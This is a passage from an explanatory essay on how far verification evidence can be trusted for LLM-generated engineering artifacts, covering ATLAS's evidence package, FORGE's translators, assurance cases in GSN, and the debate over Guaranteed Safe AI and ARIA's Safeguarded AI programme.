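The second step makes the scheme secure regardless of who wrote the filter or how. If an attacker changes the filter, the owner's software derives a different formula and the old proof normally fails. If the proof still succeeds, the changed filter also obeys the policy.

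The owner still has to trust the program that derives the formula. Andrew Appel pointed out in 2001 that this program was about 23,000 lines of C in one implementation, and that an error anywhere in it could let unsafe code through. He proposed proving safety directly from the definition of the machine's instructions, so that the owner no longer has to trust that program.

### ATLAS's evidence package

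Ma and colleagues place ATLAS in this tradition. They define a *verifiable artifact* as three things together:

(a, Π, φ)

A verifier φ accepts or rejects the evidence Π collected for the artifact a. The evidence consists of the automaton trace, the SHACL report and the solver's output, and a hash seals the package.

| Part | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton trace | The generated text has an allowed structure | Whether the names and numbers are right |
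| SHACL report | The checker found no violation of its shapes | Whether the shapes are right and applied to anything |
| Solver output | Certain formulas can, or can't, be true together | Whether the formulas describe this artifact |
| Hash | The package is the one that somebody sealed | Whether it was correct at the time |

The definition of φ has a weakness that proof-carrying code avoids. Ma and colleagues define φ as a function of the evidence alone, and it accepts when the structural, semantic and logical records all show a pass. If somebody attached the evidence for the 47 ms braking system to the version that takes 52 ms and sealed the two together, φ as defined would accept the package.

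An assessor can catch the swap by rerunning the validators on the artifact itself. Ma and colleagues designed ATLAS so that an auditor could re-check an artifact without trusting the language model. But the assurance then comes from the new run, and the old report mainly shows which checks to repeat.

#### The automaton trace

For each token, ATLAS records the automaton's state, the number of tokens the mask allowed, the token the model chose, the next state and the time taken. It also stores a hash that identifies the schema the automaton was built from. An auditor can rebuild the automaton from that schema and replay the tokens to check whether they end in an accepting state.

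The auditor could do this with the finished text alone, so the trace adds no evidence of correctness. Ma and colleagues state in a lemma that attaching the trace never changes the verdict. The trace also doesn't prove where the text came from, because anyone with the automaton can take a valid file, split it into tokens and write down the states it passes through. They would have to invent only the timings. The trace is a reliable history only if the logging software is trustworthy.

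The trace is still useful for investigating a fault. If PedalIn refers to the wrong interface, the trace shows whether the mask allowed one token or hundreds at that point, and therefore whether the schema forced the error or the model made it. In the single-file experiment, the set-up with the JSON mask recorded a complete trace for all 60 components. The mask typically allowed 156 tokens, ranging from 1 to 650.

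However, those traces describe JSON, and a separate program produced the ARXML that an engineer would deliver. ATLAS recorded no traces in the set-up with the grammar mask, and none in the test on 20 systems, because GPT-5's provider doesn't expose each step. A project that depends on a hosted model can't provide this evidence.

#### The SHACL report

A SHACL report lists violations, and a report with none counts as a pass. Such a report states that the checker ran and found nothing, but it contains no proof for a simpler program to verify. A shape that applies to ports also produces no violations if the translator failed to recognise any ports, so an assessor should ask how many elements each shape examined. In the later ATLAS study, only 24 of the 554 rules completed a check on an actual object.

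#### When "satisfiable" is enough

The logical record passes if the solver finds the formulas satisfiable. As explained earlier, that is adequate only if the formulas fix every value on which the rule depends, so the evidence is only as good as the translator that wrote them. Take the braking system with the slower controller, which breaks R4:

| Formulas given to the solver | Answer | What the answer means |
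|---|---|---|
| Total at most 50; sensor 10, controller 30, actuator 12 | Unsatisfiable | This design breaks R4 |
| Total at most 50; sensor 10, actuator 12 | Satisfiable | Some controller would satisfy R4 |
| Total at most 50 | Satisfiable | R4 does not contradict itself |

The second and third rows pass although the design is wrong. This happens if the translator misses the controller's latency, perhaps because the value is in another file. The solver can then choose any latency that works, such as zero.

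When values have a range and the solver looks for a violation, the desired answer is "unsatisfiable", which means that no violation exists. The solver has to support this answer with a proof, which some solvers can write out for a separate checker. If the formulas are satisfiable, the solver instead returns example values, which can be checked with arithmetic alone. ATLAS's definition includes a proof of unsatisfiability, but under its acceptance rule an artifact fails when the formulas are unsatisfiable. The solver can therefore produce a proof only for artifacts that fail, while an engineer would want one for designs that pass.

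#### The hash

ATLAS computes a hash from the artifact, the evidence and a timestamp. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. If an assessor's copy produces the same hash, the package has not changed since it was sealed.

The protection depends on where the project keeps the hash. Someone who can replace both the package and the stored hash can compute a new one, and the sealing program writes the timestamp without independent confirmation. ATLAS keeps its evidence in an append-only store, which helps if the engineers under assessment don't control that store. A digital signature would also identify who sealed the package. None of these measures would reveal that R4 had the wrong limit from the start.

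### What an assessor still has to trust

Take away the language model, and a fair amount is left to trust:

| Item | An error that would go unnoticed | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | R4 allows 500 ms | Independent review and labelled examples |
| Meta-model | Two unrelated kinds of "event" count as one | Review of the merged types |
| Translators | The controller's latency never reaches the solver | Tests with known faults, or a proof |
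| Verifiers | The solver overlooks a violation | A second solver, or a proof for a small checker |
| Declared facts | The actuator really takes 20 ms | Measurements on the hardware |
| Compiler, for code | The machine code differs from the source | A verified compiler, or proofs about the machine code |

Verifiers are probably the best protected of these, because many people use them and a project can often run two. Compilers have more bugs than most programmers expect. In 2011, a University of Utah team reported finding more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs with randomly generated C programs. CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves meaning, did far better, and the bugs the team found in it were in parts the proof did not cover at the time. Proofs about compiled files, such as those for the 123 open-source libraries, remove the compiler from the list but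 add a formal model of the processor.

Translators deserve more attention than they get. By Wei and colleagues' counts, the main transformations that turn Java into verifier input total about 9,200 lines. If these transformations translate the Java incorrectly, the proofs from all three verifiers may not hold for the actual controller.

Wei and colleagues distinguish *checkable* from *qualified* faithfulness. FORGE has the checkable kind: a script confirms that repeated runs produce identical files, links connect each requirement to the verifier input, and an audit for vacuous proofs checks for empty properties. Qualified faithfulness would require formal tool qualification and an argument that the transformations preserve the program's meaning, which they call substantial future work. They describe FORGE's present output as evidence that an engineer should review and trace before anyone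 trusts it.

In the braking controller, for example, suppose the transformation always drops the second condition when a branch has two, so that "pedal released and signal present" becomes "pedal released". It produces the same wrong files on every run, and every link points to the right line of Java, so all the checks on repeatability and links pass. An engineer could find the error by feeding the same sequences of events to the Java program and the extracted state machine and comparing their modes after each step. This test would be easy to automate, but it would not prove that the two always agree.

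### Fitting the evidence into an argument

Assessors don't want a folder of solver output. As *ESBMC* puts it, auditors work from structured safety cases rather than raw verification results. Such an *assurance case* is an argument that breaks a claim about the product into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree with the main claim at the top. For R4, the main claim might be that the actuator responds within 50 ms, and it would rest on these:

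- The formal rule expresses the requirement. A reviewer's approval and the examples at 50 and 51 ms support this.
- The declared latencies are true of the hardware. This needs measurements.
- The declared latencies total at most 50 ms. The solver's output supports this, together with reasons to trust the translator and the solver.
- The installed file is the one that the solver checked. The hash supports this.

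ATLAS's package contributes some evidence for the last two claims but almost none for the others. This isn't a flaw in its validators, because no program could supply a measurement by reading only the file. Still, the missing evidence makes "regulator-ready", Ma and colleagues' term for their artifacts, too strong.

Wei and colleagues plan to connect FORGE's results to assurance cases, with the recorded links as the lowest level of evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) examines whether language models can automatically review assurance cases written in GSN. A model could help find claims that lack evidence, but its approval would hardly be independent if it had also drafted the artifact.

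### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same division of labour to AI systems in general. It combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must produce a certificate proving that the system meets the specification within the world model. People would trust these three parts and the certificate, and the AI itself could remain a black box. In the braking example, R4 is a small specification and the declared latencies are a small world model.

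Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols rather than the physical world, where the danger is. A proof can correctly show that the three latencies in a model total 47 ms, but on a cold morning the actuator may take 20 ms instead of the 12 ms in the model. Dickson argues that for the threats that worry people most, nobody can build a detailed enough model or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Better proof tools don't solve this problem, because the difficulty is in knowing what to prove.

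Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in effect, that the world model can include uncertainty instead of being exact, and the verifier can then bound the worst case or the probability of harm. With an actuator that takes 8 to 20 ms, the worst case for the original brakes is 55 ms, so the verifier rejects the design and the engineers need faster parts. The system can also monitor its surroundings and switch to a simple backup if they stop matching the model. This reply works when engineers can find limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. They often can for an actuator, but it is hard to see where such limits would come from for the effects of a general-purpose AI on a whole society.

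The objection is therefore stronger for some rules than for others. R2 and R3 concern references and connections in a file, so the formal model is nearly the same as the thing it describes. R4 depends on physical measurements, and a rule that the car must stop before it hits a pedestrian would also need a model of tyres, weather and people.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the proposal in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. It set out to fund languages and tools for writing world models and specifications, AI systems that would produce solutions with certificates, and tests in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Engineers have modelled electricity grids mathematically for decades, so grids are a more favourable test than an open-ended assistant would be.
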